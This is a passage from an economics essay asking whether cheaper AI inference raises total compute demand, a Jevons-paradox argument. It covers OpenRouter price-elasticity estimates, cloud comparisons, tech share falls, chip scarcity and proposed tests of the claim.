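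The calculation also favors the Jevons argument, because it treats the whole fall in price as a result of efficiency. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the cost of a given benchmark score falls 5- to 10-fold a year, and attributes the decline to economic forces such as competition as well as to better hardware and algorithms.

### What else could have raised demand

Better models could instead explain the rise in demand. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price OpenRouter's customers paid stayed roughly constant during 2025, at about $1 per million input tokens and $2–4 per million output tokens. Over the same period, the capability index score of the model that produced the median token rose from 0.30 to 0.44. Customers therefore got much of the improvement as better answers rather than lower prices. They might have bought fewer tokens if models had become cheaper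 without becoming more capable.

The timing is also weak evidence against efficiency as the main cause. The four large companies' capital spending rose from roughly $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to over $210 billion in the third, even though Zhu's index shows no fall in prices in the first seven months of the year. But companies plan data centres long before they pay for them, so some of the 2026 spending reflects decisions from 2025, when prices were still falling.

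Models also do more work on each task. *The Price of Progress* reports that the cost of running the most advanced models rises by a factor of 3 to 18 each year because the models are larger and reason for longer. Agents add to this by rereading their whole history in every round. But efficiency may also be behind some of this growth, since a coding session that reads 5 million tokens is affordable partly because caching and compressed attention made each token cheaper. Total use doesn't show whether customers adopted agents because the price fell, which would make the extra tokens a rebound effect, or because agents could finally do the work, which would make them a result of better capabilities.

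Companies may also be building to protect their position, without waiting for demand. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, fell by 70% in a year to $62 billion. For Amazon, Google and Meta it was negative in the third quarter. Amazon told investors that AI is a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity and that it would be more convenient if the growth took 25 years. Google had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, which it will have to pay for even if demand disappoints. Such plans need funding, and outside investors' willingness to finance data centres for Meta suggests that it was easy to find.

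Meta has described a different purpose for efficiency, which is to make its Muse model profitable. The company told investors that Muse takes a lot of compute to run, and that it expects to make the model more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Meta was therefore willing to spend heavily before the savings arrived.

### Estimates of how customers respond to price

To isolate the effect of price, economists need to compare demand for the same model at different prices. Open-weight models make this possible because many companies run identical copies and charge different amounts. Demirer and colleagues used 32,539 daily observations of such companies on OpenRouter to compare the number of tokens each company processed with its price, speed and maximum context length.

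They estimated the elasticity in three ways. Comparing all models on the same day gave 0.55, but this is too low because better models tend to cost more and still attract more users. Allowing for permanent differences between models raised it to 1.08. Their preferred estimate, 1.11, also allows for lasting differences between providers. It is based on whether a provider that becomes cheaper than its rivals for a given model gains tokens that day.

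An elasticity of 1.11 is only just above the threshold, and its standard error of 0.22 implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.68 to 1.54. If the whole saving reached customers, doubling efficiency would raise total compute by 8% at the central estimate, but across the interval the change runs from a 20% fall to a 45% rise. If compute makes up only half of the price, doubling efficiency would lower total compute by 31% at the same elasticity of 1.11.

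More importantly, the 1.11 estimate measures how demand for one provider's copy of a model responds to that provider's price. Suppose two providers each process 100 billion tokens a day and the first cuts its price by about 1%. If its traffic rises to about 100.55 billion while its rival's falls to about 99.45 billion, the gap between them is about 1.11%, which gives an estimate of 1.11 even though total use has not changed. The elasticity for the whole market must therefore be lower, which is why Demirer and colleagues interpret their result as evidence against a short-run Jevons paradox. OpenRouter's software also automatically sends some requests to cheaper providers, so part of the measured response did not come from customers' own choices.

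The result is less informative about the long run. A company might take a year to redesign its work around cheap AI, but it is unlikely to do so because of one provider's price cut on a single day. In the research on road transport, the long-run rebound was more than twice the short-run rebound. Demirer and colleagues accept that sustained price falls may raise use far more than daily changes do, and they consider the huge growth in token use consistent with that.

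*State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, also describes overall demand as inelastic. It finds that businesses keep paying high prices for important tasks, while hobbyists and automated software pipelines switch to cheap models. It also finds some evidence of a Jevons paradox among very cheap, fast models, which people used for many more tasks. Its comparison is less informative than Demirer's because cheap and expensive models also differ in quality.

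The record for cloud computing is longer. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) collects estimates for rented computers, on which customers ran all kinds of software.

| What researchers measured | Price elasticity |
|---|---|
| Open-weight models on OpenRouter, comparing providers of the same model | 1.11 |
| Amazon's cloud service in 2013 | 1.2 |
| Groups of virtual machines, in a later study | 0.63–0.94 |
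| Cloud computers at fixed and varying prices | About 0.5 |

The highest figure comes from the early years of the cloud, when many companies had not yet moved their software there. Demand may have become less elastic as the market matured, which would fit Epoch AI's account of computers and phones. But the studies used different methods and covered different customers, so four estimates cannot establish a trend.

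*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports a higher figure, 1.42, from a simulated market in which the price of AI suddenly halves. The simulation can show that the paper's assumptions lead to a Jevons paradox, but it doesn't measure how real customers behave.

New models provide a different kind of evidence. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, its traffic on OpenRouter came almost entirely from the previous version. Google's cheap, fast Gemini 2.0 Flash seems to have expanded the market instead, because total use grew along with its own. Six months later, xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 quickly gained a large market share, and Demirer and colleagues saw no change in the growth of other leading models. Low prices probably helped, since one popular coding application offered the Grok model for free. But xAI also formed partnerships with coding companies,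 and the Google and xAI models both differed from earlier ones in more than price.

The 80% cut in the price of GPT-5.6 Luna that Liu reported in August 2026 would make a cleaner test, since the model presumably stayed the same. Luna's traffic would have to grow fivefold to bring in as much revenue as before. The growth needed to raise total compute depends on how much of the cut came from efficiency. If OpenAI halved the compute per token and covered the rest of the cut from its profit margin, total compute would rise if traffic more than doubled. Researchers would also have to subtract traffic that came from other models and compare the result with the growth already under way. Demirer's data end in December 2025, too early to include the cut.

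### Falling share prices and scarce chips

On 5 November 2026, technology shares had their worst day in a year, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026). Reuters reported worries about financing, about the returns on AI spending, and about whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the construction of data centres. Unlike in January 2025, the reported worries did not include a method that would reduce the need for chips.

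Nvidia's shares then fell by about 13% after its record results on 17 November, according to AiSeek's *NVIDIA posts record $115.8 billion in revenue* (2026). Nvidia had problems of its own, including an accounting investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission that AiSeek mentions, and the results were the first since its founder, Jensen Huang, stepped down as chief executive.

A share price reflects expected profits over many years, so it can fall while sales are still doubling. These falls are not evidence that demand for compute has dropped, but they do support the view that easy finance contributed to the boom. If lenders and shareholders become less willing to fund data centres, and construction slows while efficiency keeps improving, finance will look like a more important cause of the earlier growth.

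Some customers are also trying to limit their costs. Demirer and colleagues found that most tokens on OpenRouter came from models well below the best available, which suggests that many users do not think the best models are worth the extra money. Switching to a cheaper model usually reduces the compute behind each token, and it reduces the customer's bill unless they then use many more tokens.

Supply limits make demand harder to measure. Epoch AI says that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, and Microsoft lowered its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies delivered capacity late. When every available chip is in use, sales figures reflect how many chips factories can make, not how many customers would buy at the current price. A shortage of electricity or memory chips would also keep sales below demand.

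Under such a shortage, an efficiency gain cannot change total compute until suppliers expand. Suppose the world has a fixed number of chips and a new method doubles the tokens each one produces. Providers must then lower the price until customers buy twice as many tokens. If the price elasticity of demand is 1.5, the price falls by 37% and each chip earns 26% more than before, which encourages companies to order more chips. If it is 0.5, the price falls by 75% and each chip earns half as much, which discourages them from ordering more.

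### What would refute the argument

A sceptic could object that the Jevons argument can't be proved wrong. Its supporters say that companies need to build more data centres when chips are scarce, and also when a new method makes AI cheap, because demand will then grow. If they predict more building in either case, growth in building can't confirm the argument.

The objection is fair when the argument consists of a slogan and a chart of rising investment. The economic claim is more specific, because it requires an elasticity above 1 over a stated period. How to test it depends on whether chips are scarce. If they are, a widely adopted method that saves compute should raise the rent companies pay for a chip. A fall in rents after such a method spreads would count against the claim, unless a loss of finance or an economic slump explained it. If chips are plentiful, the test is how much compute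 is used. Halving the compute per token should more than double the number of tokens used across the market, beyond the growth that better models and new customers would have caused anyway.

A single company's product can partly test whether efficiency raises compute demand. If Meta makes Muse ten times as efficient entirely by reducing the compute for each use, people will have to use it ten times as much for Muse to need as many chips as before. Growth of more than ten times would be only weak evidence that efficiency raised demand, because a new product attracts users for many reasons. If use grew only five times, Muse would need half as many chips, even with the growth from those other causes.
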